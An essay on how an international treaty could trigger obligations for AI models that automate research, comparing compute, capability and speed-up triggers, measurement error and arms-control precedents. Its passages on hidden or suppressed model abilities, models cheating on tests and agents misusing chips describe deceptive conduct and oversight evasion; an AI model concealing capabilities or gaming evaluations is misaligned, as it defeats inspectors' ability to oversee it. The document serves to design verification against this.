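A trigger is the finding that brings a treaty obligation into force for a run or a model. Negotiators have to choose it before anyone tests a checkpoint, and their choice determines what inspectors will have to prove. Suppose the final checkpoint in the invented case scores 75% on the secret research tasks. If the treaty restricts every model that scores above 60%, the score is enough to trigger the restriction. If the treaty bans training runs meant to automate research, the score is evidence of that purpose but doesn't prove it, because a commercial programming assistant could score as high.

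### Four possible triggers

A treaty's obligations could depend on the purpose a developer declares, the computation a training run uses, the capability inspectors measure, or how much AI speeds up the developer's own research.

| Trigger | What outsiders can observe | When it can apply | How a developer could game it | Whom it catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared purpose | A statement, and the documents and staff behind it | Before the run | State a different purpose | Developers that admit to automating research |
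| Computation used | Chips, electricity and activity logs | Before or during the run | Hide chips, split the run or improve its algorithms | Everyone who trains a large model, including one that only makes videos |
| Measured capability | Scores of checkpoints | Mostly late in the run | Weaken the checkpoint or postpone training | Every developer whose model is good at research |
| Observed speed-up | Internal records of research output | Once the model is at work | Withhold records or understate AI's share | Developers that rely heavily on their own models |

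A declared purpose is the easiest trigger to apply and the easiest to evade, since the developer can simply declare a different purpose. Declarations are still useful because a treaty can make a false one itself a violation. If inspectors later found that a model declared as an office assistant was running most of the developer's research, they could hold the developer to its declaration.

Computation is easier to check because it needs chips and electricity. Daley points out that a large run is fairly visible and can leave evidence before the model is finished. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) describe how a state could roughly estimate the number of operations from the energy reaching a datacentre. They expect this to catch only large violations. An owner could mask the datacentre's consumption by placing it inside a power plant,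 or spread the work over several smaller sites. Inspectors could visit a site, but they would probably need activity logs from its chips to know whether it had carried out a forbidden run.

The larger problem is that the same amount of computation produces a more capable model every year. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) cites an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for three years, a developer could stay within a fixed limit and still train a model that would have needed 27 times the limit at the start. To keep the maximum capability constant, the treaty body would have to cut the limit to a twenty-seventh of its original value.

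Negotiators would also have to decide which computation to count. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes computation thresholds as an "initial filter" for models that may pose a high risk, and notes a disagreement over whether they should cover post-training and the computation used to run a model. R1-Zero's contest score, for example, rose sharply after a stage of reinforcement learning that used little computation. That stage would be excluded if only pre-training counted, and would add little to the total even if all computation did.

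Measured capability avoids this problem because a test reflects improvements from algorithms, post-training and extra thinking time alike. The arguments over it follow.

Observed speed-up comes closest to what rival governments fear. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) defines such a threshold, which came out of a two-day workshop with participants from several countries. A laboratory crosses it when giving up its AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers.

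The definition implies a rough threshold. If staff produce u times as much with AI as without it, giving up AI reduces their output by a share of 1 − 1/u. If output is proportional to the number of staff, losing half of them halves output, so the laboratory crosses the threshold when u exceeds 2. But researchers who share a limited supply of chips may slow one another down. If output grows only with the square root of staff numbers, losing half of them reduces output by 29%, and the threshold falls to a u of about 1.4.

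The estimates from Anthropic's staff and from Kwa would both put the company past the threshold under either assumption, but neither estimate is settled. A treaty could hardly impose heavy duties based on a number that people with far better access than foreign inspectors can't agree on. The trigger also applies only after the developer has started using the model. It would be most useful as a backstop for models that a developer never sells, since it reflects gains from a better harness or from thousands of copies working together, which tests of a single checkpoint may miss.

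### The arguments over measured capability

The main advantage of a capability trigger is that inspectors don't have to determine a developer's intent. They report what the checkpoint did on agreed tasks, and the treaty obligation depends on that result. This still requires some judgement, because the result can depend on how testers count cheating, as METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol showed. Two governments could therefore accept the same test and still dispute the score. But they can agree on a counting rule beforehand and rerun a disputed task, whereas they have no comparable procedure for establishing what a chief executive privately plans to do.

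A capability trigger also stays in force when plans change. The developer in the invented case might at first intend to sell an assistant, then find after six months that it earns more by using the model to build a successor. A government might requisition the weights, or a thief might copy them. The model's capabilities would be the same in each case, but a treaty that had exempted the run from inspection because its purpose was commercial would have no duties left to enforce.

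The best reply is that ability alone doesn't produce a research workforce. If each copy of a model needs eight chips, an owner with 100,000 chips can run 12,500 copies, while an owner with 100 chips can run only twelve. Two models with the same score can therefore pose very different dangers. A sensible capability rule would base duties on both the score and the computing power available to the model's owner.

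#### It catches every leading developer

If a high score triggered treaty obligations and most commercial runs scored high, as in the earlier example, about 95% of the runs affected would be commercial. Requiring a halt after every high score would stop most of the frontier industry, and a government that sabotaged high-scoring runs would nearly always hit a commercial run by mistake.

This objection is decisive against a single severe penalty but much weaker against graduated duties, since the lowest level would require little and involve no accusation. Clymer and colleagues propose staged duties for developers. By the time AI agents automate most internal research, a developer should understand the safety-critical details of how it trains and tests its systems, and be able to detect agents that misuse its chips. By the time agents can dramatically accelerate progress towards catastrophic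 capabilities, it should promptly tell its own government about new dangers and protect its software from well-resourced thieves. Daley adds consequences for states that break an agreement, such as closer inspection or the loss of reciprocal market access. A treaty could combine these ideas in a scale such as the following.

| Finding | Duty |
|---|---|
| The run will pass a computation limit | Declare it, commit to its checkpoints and admit inspectors |
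| A checkpoint can greatly speed up research that people direct | Secure the weights and report how much research the model does internally |
| A checkpoint can complete research projects with little human help | Cap the chips it may use for AI research and seek approval for further training |
| The developer concealed ability or refused a required test | Accept the highest level of duties and wider inspection of its other runs |

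Most leading commercial developers would reach the second row. The duties there would cost them money, but a company with such a valuable model has its own reasons to guard the weights. A rule that covers the leading developers in both countries is also easier to defend at home than one that requires inspectors to single out a suspect.

#### It comes late

A finished checkpoint gives the best measurement of capability, but by then its owner can already copy it. Daley cautions that inspectors who detect a forbidden run only after this point provide information but no warning. Scher and colleagues add that once a model can substantially automate AI development, governments must control the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones, which requires more intrusive inspection.

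Long preparation times make the timing problem worse. According to Clymer and colleagues, most of the safety practices they discuss take more than two years to prepare. At the 131-day doubling time that METR estimated in January, models' time horizons would grow nearly fiftyfold in two years. A developer that began work on security when a checkpoint crossed the threshold would finish long after far better models had replaced that checkpoint.

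Negotiators can set the capability trigger well below the level they fear, though this would catch still more commercial models. Or they can impose the lighter duties before a run begins, based on the computation it will use, and make only the heavier duties depend on test results. The second approach seems better because inspectors need to be on site before post-training anyway to test checkpoints at the right moments.

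#### It rewards a weak showing

Under a capability trigger, a developer benefits when its models score low, so the treaty creates a motive for underpowering. It may also discourage developers from looking for dangerous abilities in their own models if a high internal score would trigger obligations.

A developer has more reason to hide a capability when the duties it triggers are more expensive. Let D be the cost of complying honestly, P the extra penalty for concealment, and q the chance that inspectors detect it. A developer that hides the capability pays D + P if it is caught and nothing otherwise, so hiding costs less on average when q is below D / (D + P). If the penalty is four times the cost of the duties, inspectors need to catch at least one concealment in five to deter it. If the duties become ten times as expensive and the penalty stays the same, they need to catch more than 71%.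 Developers therefore have the most reason to cheat at the top of the scale, where a mistake does the most harm, and the auditing game gives little reason to expect a detection rate that high.

The best remedy is to treat high and low scores differently. The treaty could count the highest valid result from any source, including earlier checkpoints, the public product and the developer's own research records. To hide a dangerous ability, a developer would have to suppress it everywhere, including in the product it sells. A low score would not end the developer's basic duties, and refusing a test would count as a high score. Developers that reported a dangerous ability before inspectors found it could receive lighter terms, which would reduce the incentive to avoid looking for such abilities.

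### Why a treaty might keep a test of intent

A rule based only on capability doesn't cover a developer that tries and fails to build an automated researcher, even though that developer will probably try again. It also imposes the same obligations on a hospital's AI research assistant and a secret military project if their evaluation scores match. For both reasons, negotiators may want to keep purpose in the treaty, provided that inspectors can check it against physical evidence.

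The Chemical Weapons Convention counts toxic chemicals and their precursors as weapons unless their owner intends them for permitted purposes, "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Waterworks, for example, use chlorine to disinfect drinking water, but armies have used it as a poison gas. If a small waterworks held a hundred times as much chlorine as it could ever use, inspectors could see that the stock was inconsistent with its stated purpose without knowing what the manager intended. The definition also covers toxic chemicals invented after it was written, and similar breadth would be a great advantage in a field that changes as fast as AI.

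For AI, "types" might include the training tasks the developer chose, such as designing experiments or training other models. "Quantities" might mean the number of chips assigned to each use. Suppose the owner in the invented case declares that 80,000 of its 100,000 chips will serve customers. If inspectors later find 20,000 chips serving customers and 70,000 running research agents, they have strong evidence against the declaration, regardless of the model's evaluation scores.

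The comparison with chemical weapons fails in two ways. Making chemical weapons is forbidden in any amount, while using AI to do AI research is ordinary business practice at the leading companies. The treaty would have to set how much of it a commercial developer may do, and no accepted figure exists. Chips are also far easier to repurpose than a chemical plant. An owner could use them to serve customers during an inspection and switch them to research afterwards, so inspectors would need continuous records of chip use.

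This consistency test would work best alongside a capability trigger. The score would set the developer's duties, while the purpose, checked against types and quantities, would determine whether the developer qualifies for an exemption and how seriously other states should take a breach. Without those physical checks, inspectors would have to rely on testimony and espionage to judge intent.

### Two precedents for a capability rule

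Cold War negotiators had to deal with weapons that could serve more than one role. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), or ABM Treaty, restricted American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. Both countries also had anti-aircraft defences, which either might have tried to secretly upgrade to stop missiles. Article VI(a) therefore forbade them to give non-ABM missiles, launchers or radars "capabilities to counter strategic ballistic missiles", or "to test them in an ABM mode".

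The capability half of this rule is harder to verify than the testing half. An improved radar might have some ability against warheads even if no one has used it that way, and the articles don't specify how much ability is too much. The other side can at least hope to observe a test. The treaty's definitions also rely on tests. An interceptor counts as an ABM missile if a state built and deployed it for that role, or if it is "of a type tested in an ABM mode". A state could dispute the first condition by claiming a different purpose, but that claim would not affect the second.

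Article XII relied on each side's own technical means of verification, such as satellites, and banned deliberate concealment from them. Ambiguous cases went to a joint Standing Consultative Commission. According to NTI, a nuclear security organisation, an agreed statement also required the parties to discuss limits on any future systems that used different physical principles. An AI treaty would need a similar forum if developers found a way to build capable models without large training runs.

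A direct translation of Article VI(a) would forbid developers to give commercial models the ability to automate AI research, or to test them in that role. The first ban would be very hard to obey, because ordinary improvements in a model's programming also make it better at AI research. A ban on formal tests would do harm, because developers would lose their warning of dangerous abilities that their models would still have. A test ban held back interceptors because a general would be reluctant to rely on one that had never hit a target, but a developer can put an untested model to work and see whether it helps.

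The later SALT II agreement, the *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), offers a better model. The two sides wanted to limit missiles that carry several warheads, each aimed at a different target, but neither could see from outside how many warheads a missile in its silo carried. They therefore agreed that a missile counts as a multiple-warhead missile if it is of a type that its owner has "flight-tested with two or more independently targetable reentry vehicles", even if the owner has also tested it with one. Article II(5) applies the same principle to launchers "of the types developed and tested" for such missiles.

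Under this rule, a weak showing in a later test didn't change how a missile was counted, because a test with a single warhead could not undo an earlier one with several. The treaty also defined a cruise missile's range as the furthest it could fly before running out of fuel, regardless of how far its owner meant to send it. It counted every long-range missile launcher in two Soviet areas, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, towards the multiple-warhead limit, so nobody had to establish what each silo there contained. START I, a 1991 treaty, replaced the yes-or-no count with a number. In the United States Department of State's *START Treaty*, each missile of a new type counts as carrying the largest number of warheads with which its owner has flight-tested that type.

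Applied to AI, the rule would impose the corresponding duties for every model of a given type once any version of that type had passed the research threshold under valid conditions. An inspector who got a low score from the final checkpoint could still rely on a high score from an earlier one.

The main difficulty is defining "type". Two missiles of one type share a physical design, but a model can have thousands of descendants, some with nearly all its abilities and some with very few. The audit trail that Scher and Thiergart describe could show which models descend from a tested checkpoint, but it would not cover ability that passes through training data. For example, DeepSeek trained smaller models on its own model's solutions, and they gained some of its skill without inheriting any of its weights. A treaty might have to include models trained mainly on the outputs of a listed model and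 let a technical body decide the hard cases.

SALT II also exempted a plane that had changed roles and would otherwise count as a heavy bomber, provided it had "functionally related observable differences" showing that it could not do a bomber's work. The Soviet Union undertook to give 31 Myasishchev tanker planes such features within six months of the treaty's entry into force. A developer might ask for the same treatment after removing a model's research skills. Inspectors should be slow to grant it, because a skill that seems to be gone may only be hidden, as in the auditing game, and a model has no external feature comparable to a missing bomb bay that would let them confirm the change.

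Watching a missile release several warheads gives a much clearer answer than a score of 58% or 62%, so a treaty on models needs a numerical margin for measurement error. Missile tests take place in the open air, but model tests can take place in any locked datacentre. The negotiators could cap the number of missiles because missiles are countable objects, but a treaty that classified a model by type would still have to limit how many copies its owner ran.

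Neither country ratified SALT II, so it never entered into force, but both honoured its terms until 1986, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Its counting rules are therefore evidence of what rivals could agree on and follow for some years, but weaker evidence of how well such rules survive a serious dispute.

### How MIRI's draft treaty combines the triggers

MIRI's draft, which Scher and colleagues present in full, is the one that would require states to hand over checkpoints. It would halt progress towards superintelligence, by which it means AI capable of destroying humanity. It relies first on the amount of computation in each training run, which Article IV measures in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps that chips perform.

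| Size of run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No oversight |
| Above 10^22, up to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval by inspectors, approved techniques only, checkpoints on request |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Any run above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, unless the technical body authorises an exception |

The ban is strict by current standards. DeepSeek-V3 used about three times the limit, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) cites an estimate that by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than ten times the limit. If the hypothetical run used 10,000 H100 chips at 40% of their full speed, it would pass the limit of 10^24 FLOP in about three days and become illegal under this draft before it had produced a checkpoint worth testing.

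The lower limit on post-training mainly targets existing models whose weights may be public. Judging by R1-Zero, it is well placed. If DeepSeek's chips were as fast as H100s and ran at between a quarter and a third of full speed, the reinforcement learning that transformed a public base model into R1-Zero took roughly 0.9 to 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, which would put it almost exactly at the limit.

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by the capabilities of the finished system. They chose to limit computation instead because nobody can confidently predict before training what a model will be able to do. They also cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, as an example of how a number can prevent disputes over the meaning of words. The introduction to another version of the text, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, describes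 many of the draft treaty's own numbers as a best guess.

#### Pauses for worrisome capabilities

Under the draft treaty, capability becomes relevant once a permitted run has started. The Coalition Technical Body, the proposed inspectorate, may demand checkpoints, including the final model, at any time. If monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the body can pause that run or a whole class of runs until it considers them safe.

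The draft doesn't define "worrisome", so the inspectorate can respond to a danger nobody foresaw, which a fixed list of tests wouldn't allow. But a developer can't know in advance which score would stop its run, and a rival could press for a pause over an ordinary commercial skill. A published list of research tests and threshold scores, with a separate power to act on unforeseen dangers, would give developers more certainty and make a politically motivated pause easier to recognise.

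The power to pause may also be weaker than it looks. Article III gives each member of the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, a veto over the inspectorate's decisions. Under that wording, either could veto a pause of its own run. Each has more control before the run starts, because American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it in writing at the site, and either may refuse.

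By contrast, *Article IV* on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* doesn't require approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Thirty days of silence from the inspectorate counts as consent unless it asks for more time. The inspectorate doesn't share information about declared runs with other governments unless it finds a violation, while the version by Scher and colleagues shares that information with the United States and China. The website version protects secrets better, but a suspicious government would have to trust the inspectorate when it reports no violation.

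#### Reviews that adjust the limits

Article XIII allows the inspectorate to test models from permitted runs to learn whether the treaty's limits need revising. If a model trained with 5 × 10^23 FLOP did research as well as older models trained with twenty times as much, the inspectorate could propose a lower limit. In an emergency, its director could impose one immediately for 30 days. The limit would then lapse unless the Executive Council approved it, and each member would again have a veto.

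Such a review affects future runs, so any restriction on the tested model itself would have to come from the power to pause or from some other article. Capability testing therefore serves mainly to keep the computation limit up to date, a modest but realistic job. An inspectorate that tests many small models with the same tasks can detect a trend even if its measurement of each model is rough. Reviewers could also test for specialisation by examining training data, as Scher and colleagues suggest, for signs that a developer is training a model for dangerous tasks such as automating AI research.

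#### Where intent comes back

Purpose still matters under the draft. The inspectorate may approve larger runs for activities it considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, so an applicant has to say what its model is for. Full checkpoint inspection would be most important for these exceptions, because they could allow models well above the general limit.

Article II also creates a presumption about intent. If a developer exceeds the limits without authorisation, its work "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". Inspectors would have to prove only how much computation the developer used, which is easier than proving intent. However, the presumption would attribute the same aim to a secret state project and to a company that had miscounted its operations. The draft provides no express way to rebut it.

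The consequences could be grave, because Article XII permits sabotage and even military strikes against activities aimed at superintelligence. Such action must be necessary, proportionate and, except in emergencies, a last resort. A fairer rule would let the accused party rebut the presumption within a few days by opening its records and handing over the checkpoint.

### Domestic rules and company thresholds

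The European Union's AI Act already combines capability and computation by presuming that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if it was trained with enough computation. A treaty could use a similar presumption for research ability. The developer of a large model would then have to show that the model was weak, although inspectors would still need to rule out poor elicitation and underpowered tests before accepting a low score.

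OpenAI judges its levels of self-improvement by test results, so they are closer to a direct capability trigger. Anthropic's test of a sustained twofold acceleration depends on observed speed-up. The two approaches can give different results for the same model. A model that fails hard tests when working alone may still accelerate research when thousands of copies work under human direction, and one that passes may achieve little if the laboratory is short of chips. Both companies do most of the measuring themselves.

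In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes that American law require qualified third parties, rather than developers, to test every model above a computation threshold for four kinds of risk, one of which is automated research that could accelerate the others. The government could block a model's deployment if the results showed an unacceptable risk. Using computation to select models for testing and capability to decide what happens to them is workable. A treaty would need to define "deployment" carefully, because a research-automation model may never reach a customer. The same test would have to come before the developer's own researchers could use the model at scale.

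## Setting a capability threshold that allows for measurement error

Suppose negotiators agree that a model is dangerous once its 50% time horizon reaches 40 hours, a skilled person's working week. Inspectors must act before they measure 40 hours, because the developer may be able to get better performance from the model than inspectors can, and the model may improve before the next inspection. The treaty therefore needs both a danger level, which is the ability that governments want to control, and a lower action level, which is the score at which inspectors must respond.

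### From the danger level to the action level

Let D be the danger level and m the horizon that inspectors measure. If the owner could get a horizon g times as long from the same checkpoint, the true horizon is m × g. Here g is the elicitation gap, expressed as a ratio. If horizons double every T months and the next test is t months away, the horizon will by then have grown by a factor of 2^(t/T). The model stays below the danger level until the next test if

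m × g × 2^(t/T) < D

Dividing both sides by the gap and the growth gives the highest score that inspectors can safely leave alone:

action level = D / (g × 2^(t/T))

Suppose the danger level is 40 hours, the gap is 2, the doubling time is four months, and tests are two months apart. Growth between tests is then a factor of 1.41, so the action level is 40 / (2 × 1.41), or about 14 hours. With a gap of 4, it is about 7 hours.

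| Time between tests | Gap of 1 | Gap of 2 | Gap of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 34 hours | 17 hours | 8 hours |
| 2 months | 28 hours | 14 hours | 7 hours |
| 6 months | 14 hours | 7 hours | 3.5 hours |

Inspectors who test every six months with a gap of 2 need the same action level as inspectors who test every two months with a gap of 4. More frequent testing can therefore make up for poor elicitation, up to a point. The interval should also include the time testing takes. If inspectors need two weeks to produce a result, the action level in the main example falls from 14 hours to 13.

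Both terms in the denominator are uncertain. The four-month doubling time describes progress across the industry, but a single run can jump within days, as R1-Zero did, so during post-training inspectors should use the fastest growth they have seen in a comparable stage. Long forecasts are even less certain. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits four differently shaped growth curves to METR's results equally well, although the curves diverge later. An inspectorate also needs evidence for the gap and should not simply assert a value of 2. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises a developer for a similar omission, because it listed its elicitation methods without showing that they match what a determined misuser would try.

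### What a lower action level costs

A false alarm here is a flagged model that would have stayed below the danger level until the next test. For an idea of how many there might be, consider METR's results from earlier in 2026, which gave horizons of 5.9 hours for GPT-5.2, 11.3 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 12 for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 for an early Claude Mythos Preview. An action level of 14 hours would flag only Mythos Preview, while one of 7 hours would also flag Sol and Opus 4.6. If the true gap is 2, both of those would be false alarms, because even Opus 4.6 would have a true horizon of 24 hours, rising to 34 by the next test, which is still below the danger level.

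Ordinary leading models also reach the action level one doubling time sooner, in this case four months, for every doubling of the assumed gap. A treaty could use this to give developers a reason to cooperate. If a developer shares its harness and lets inspectors fine-tune the checkpoint, the inspectors can justify a smaller gap and therefore a higher action level. A developer that offers only query access would be held to the 7-hour action level.

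### How often noise would flag a model

In January, METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and stressed that this uncertainty should be taken seriously. METR's later figures narrow the interval for that model. But the interval for Opus 4.6, whose estimate is closer to the action level, is proportionally as wide as the January interval.

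The calculation uses logarithms because these errors are better treated as multiples than as hours. On this scale, the January interval spans ln(20.42/1.82), or 2.42. A 95% interval covers about 3.92 standard errors, so one standard error is 0.62. If the errors follow a bell curve on this scale, which is only roughly true, a model would be flagged at an action level of 14 hours as follows.

| Average result over many tests | Chance that one test flags the model |
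|---|---|
| 7 hours | 13% |
| 10 hours | 29% |
| 13 hours | 45% |
| 20 hours | 72% |
| 28 hours | 87% |

A single test classifies a model just under the threshold little better than chance. Negotiators could lower the action level again to allow for this. To have a 95% chance of catching a model that averages 14 hours, they would have to set the level at about 5 hours, which would flag GPT-5.2 and narrowly miss Opus 4.5. Combining pessimistic assumptions about the gap, growth and noise soon produces a limit that every leading commercial model would exceed.

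Reducing the noise would be better. METR calculates its intervals by resampling tasks, so much of the error comes from which tasks are in the suite, and rerunning the same tasks would not remove it. Averaging the scores from four tests, each on a separate set of new tasks, would halve the standard error. Inspectors should also publish the interval with every score. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes trials in which Opus 4.5 improved experts' work on a biological task by a factor of 1.97, when Anthropic's warning threshold was 2. Anthropic gave no confidence interval, so the result can't show whether the model was really below the threshold.

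### What nuclear testing shows about error

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty's limit of 150 kilotons raised the same problem. Each side estimated the size of the other's explosions from seismic waves, and American officials put the uncertainty at a factor of two. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a report for the United States Congress, explains that measurement error would make about half of all tests at exactly 150 kilotons appear to exceed the limit. About 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests appeared to exceed it, as did a similar number of American ones. The overall pattern was consistent with both countries obeying the treaty.

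Systematic error, or bias, was a bigger problem. Rock under the Nevada test site absorbs seismic waves strongly, so a formula based on Nevada overestimates the yield of explosions elsewhere. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska was estimated at 300 kilotons. *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) attributes incorrect claims of Soviet cheating to a failure to correct for such differences.

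Random measurement error did little to help a country cheat. The Office of Technology Assessment calculated that a 300-kiloton test had less than a 1 in 40 chance of measuring 150 kilotons or below, and that the chance of three such tests all doing so was roughly 1 in 64,000. This applies only partly to AI. A developer can't predict the random error in a test either, but the elicitation gap is a bias that lowers every score, and the developer can widen it by withholding help with elicitation.

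For nuclear tests, the remedy was for each side to calibrate its measurements on explosions of known size at the other's test site. AI inspectors could similarly estimate g by practicing on an older model, as they would for a half-trained checkpoint. They would still need to allow for the possibility that the developer helps them more with the old model than with the new one.

### Danger levels beyond the range of the tests

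METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. With a gap of 2 and two months between tests, the highest danger level that inspectors could enforce using such a suite is 16 × 2 × 1.41, or about 45 hours. If governments set the danger level at 200 hours, the action level would be 71 hours. Models at 40 and 100 hours would both score "at least 16", so inspectors could not tell them apart and would have to act against every leading model or none.

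Assuming a larger gap would bring the action level back within range, but it would also flag models far below the danger level. The inspectorate needs longer tasks instead. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful* (2025) recommends testing both at the critical level and within a margin of it, and setting the threshold when designing the test rather than when debating the result.

Until those tasks exist, a treaty could base its threshold on the speed of progress. Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold that a company crosses when its models improve at five times a fixed baseline rate from an earlier period for at least three months. They measure improvement with a version of Epoch AI's capability index, to which harder benchmarks can be added as models max out the old ones. Opus 4.5 scored 145, and Mythos Preview scored 161 about four and a half months later. That is 43.6 points a year, 2.7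 times the baseline of 16.4. Mythos Preview would have needed about 175 to cross the threshold.

This rule doesn't require tasks that take people weeks, but it gives poor early warning. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that it detects acceleration that happened before the newest model could help with research, and that a company could delay a release to stay under the limit.

### Responding to a score near the line

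Flags are often wrong, so the first response should take little effort and be easy to reverse. For the hypothetical danger level of 40 hours, the sequence of responses might be as follows.

| Response | When it applies | Who decides | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retest with new tasks and more access | Any score from 7 to 28 hours | Inspectors | Two weeks |
| Demand explanations | Combined result above 14 hours | Head of the inspection | One further week |
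| Restrict use for AI research | Still above 14 hours after checking the explanation | Technical body | Until the next test |
| Pause the run | Combined result above 28 hours, or refusal of a retest | Independent panel | Two weeks, renewable |

At 28 hours, the model would reach the danger level within two months even if the inspectors had missed nothing. Using the last row therefore requires tasks that give reliable measurements up to at least 28 hours, which METR's current suite does not provide.

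How inspectors combine results matters as much as how many tests they run. The table below assumes each test uses separate tasks and has the standard error calculated above. The average is a geometric mean.

| Rule for flagging | 10-hour model flagged | 28-hour model missed |
|---|---|---|
| One test above 14 hours | 29% | 13% |
| Two tests, both above 14 hours | 9% | 24% |
| Average of two tests above 14 hours | 22% | 6% |
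| Average of four tests above 14 hours | 14% | 1% |

Requiring two high scores protects honest developers from false positives but nearly doubles the chance of missing the stronger model. Averaging the scores reduces both errors. Inspectors should therefore retest checkpoints that score just below the threshold as well as those that score above it, and they shouldn't let a developer discard an unwelcome result.

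An explanation can show that a score is inflated, for example because the tasks leaked. But an innocent commercial purpose would not end the process, because it doesn't make the model less capable. Restricting research use would not affect customers and would burden an honest seller less than a pause would, although the leading companies now rely on their own models for research.

The weights don't improve during a pause, so the growth term becomes 1 and the action level rises from 14 hours to 20. It would then be safe to hold a model at 16 hours for better tests. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of about $2 per chip-hour for R1-Zero. At that price, stopping 10,000 chips for two weeks would cost about $6.7 million, not counting any commercial loss from the delay.

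The sequence has two weaknesses. A two-week retest takes longer than R1-Zero's whole reinforcement learning stage, so the developer would have to postpone such training until the retest is finished. Also, a checkpoint that someone has deliberately weakened to score 5 hours never enters the sequence.

An international inspectorate should alert the developer's own government to a flag at once, but tell a rival government only after the retest. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that Google DeepMind has promised to share information with authorities when a model reaches a critical capability level, and argues that such notice gives regulators time to prepare. But telling a rival government about an unconfirmed flag could provoke an attack.

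None of these responses is an accusation of breaking the treaty. If the treaty banned models above 40 hours, inspectors would need a single score of about 110 hours to be 95% confident that the model's average result was over the limit. Nuclear negotiators also kept a margin between the limit and an accusation. They agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would be grounds for consultation but would not count as a violation. The Office of Technology Assessment thought it would take an estimate of 180 to 190 kilotons to conclude that a violation was likely.

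### Who decides, and how a developer appeals

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Decision framework for evaluating compliance with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty* lists what an official might weigh when a nuclear test appears too large: the uncertainty of the data, how likely and how serious a violation would be, the value of responding correctly or wrongly, and the effect on future cheating. Inspectors can supply the uncertainty, but the rest are policy judgements, so the people who produce the score shouldn't also be the ones who order a pause.

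A vote by the two rivals alone would usually end in deadlock. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty gives the decision to a larger group, the 51-member Executive Council. A state requesting an on-site inspection must persuade 30 members, and may have to pay the preparation costs if it fails (Foreign Service Journal, 2009). An AI panel could include members from states without a leading developer. It also needs a rule for deadlock, such as letting the first two-week pause stand but requiring a majority to renew it. This would protect against a dangerous run without letting one government stop a commercial run indefinitely.

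A developer should be able to appeal, through its government, within a few days. It could argue that a task was faulty, that the testers counted cheating wrongly, that they tested the wrong checkpoint, or that the combined result is within measurement error. It could not dispute the danger level, which governments had set. The developer would see its own transcripts and scores, while a separate team reviewed the secret tasks and repeated the test with new ones. The restriction would stay in force during the appeal. If the appeal succeeded, the inspectorate would pay for the idle chips from a common fund, since charging the requesting state might discourage justified requests.

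### How thresholds age

A change to the test can change a model's score even if the model stays the same. In March, METR (2026) corrected a feature of its curve-fitting that had raised the 50% horizons of strong models and generally lowered 80% horizons. A correction like this could move a model across the threshold, so the treaty should name the version of the test, the success rate and the fitting method. When METR introduced its current suite, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some were no longer available. The inspectorate should therefore keep working copies of older models to run on each new version of the test.

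A fixed threshold also becomes less useful as models improve. If METR's lower bound of 16 hours in May doubled every four months, the best models would have measured about 38 hours by October, and with a gap of 2 they would have passed the hypothetical danger level well before then. The threshold would then flag every leading developer and no longer help inspectors choose where to look.

Defining the limit relative to the market, for example as twice the horizon of the best commercial model, would let the limit rise eightfold in a year at the same rate of growth. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) warns that judging each model against its predecessors can gradually normalise intolerable risks. Anterola and colleagues fix their baseline period for a related reason. With a moving baseline, steady acceleration would raise the trend and might never count as a break from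 it.

Negotiators could have a technical body update the tasks, the noise estimate, the gap and the doubling time and publish its evidence, but let only governments change the danger level. If the doubling time fell from four months to three, the technical body could lower the action level from 14 hours to 12.6 without a new negotiation. The draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lets its inspectorate choose and update its test methods. Daley recommends short cycles of joint testing, because scientists took two decades to prepare the nuclear test ban's monitoring system.

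The Office of Technology Assessment suggested starting with a limit that existing instruments could verify and tightening it as experience grew. An AI treaty would reverse this order. It could start with a cautious gap of 4 and raise the action level as calibration showed that inspectors were missing less.

### What counts as adequate verification

Governments can't calculate whether a 6% chance of missing a dangerous model is acceptable. It depends on what they think a missed model would do and what they would lose without a treaty. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that capability thresholds often leave out the circumstances that determine how much harm follows, so a capability score is only part of that judgement.

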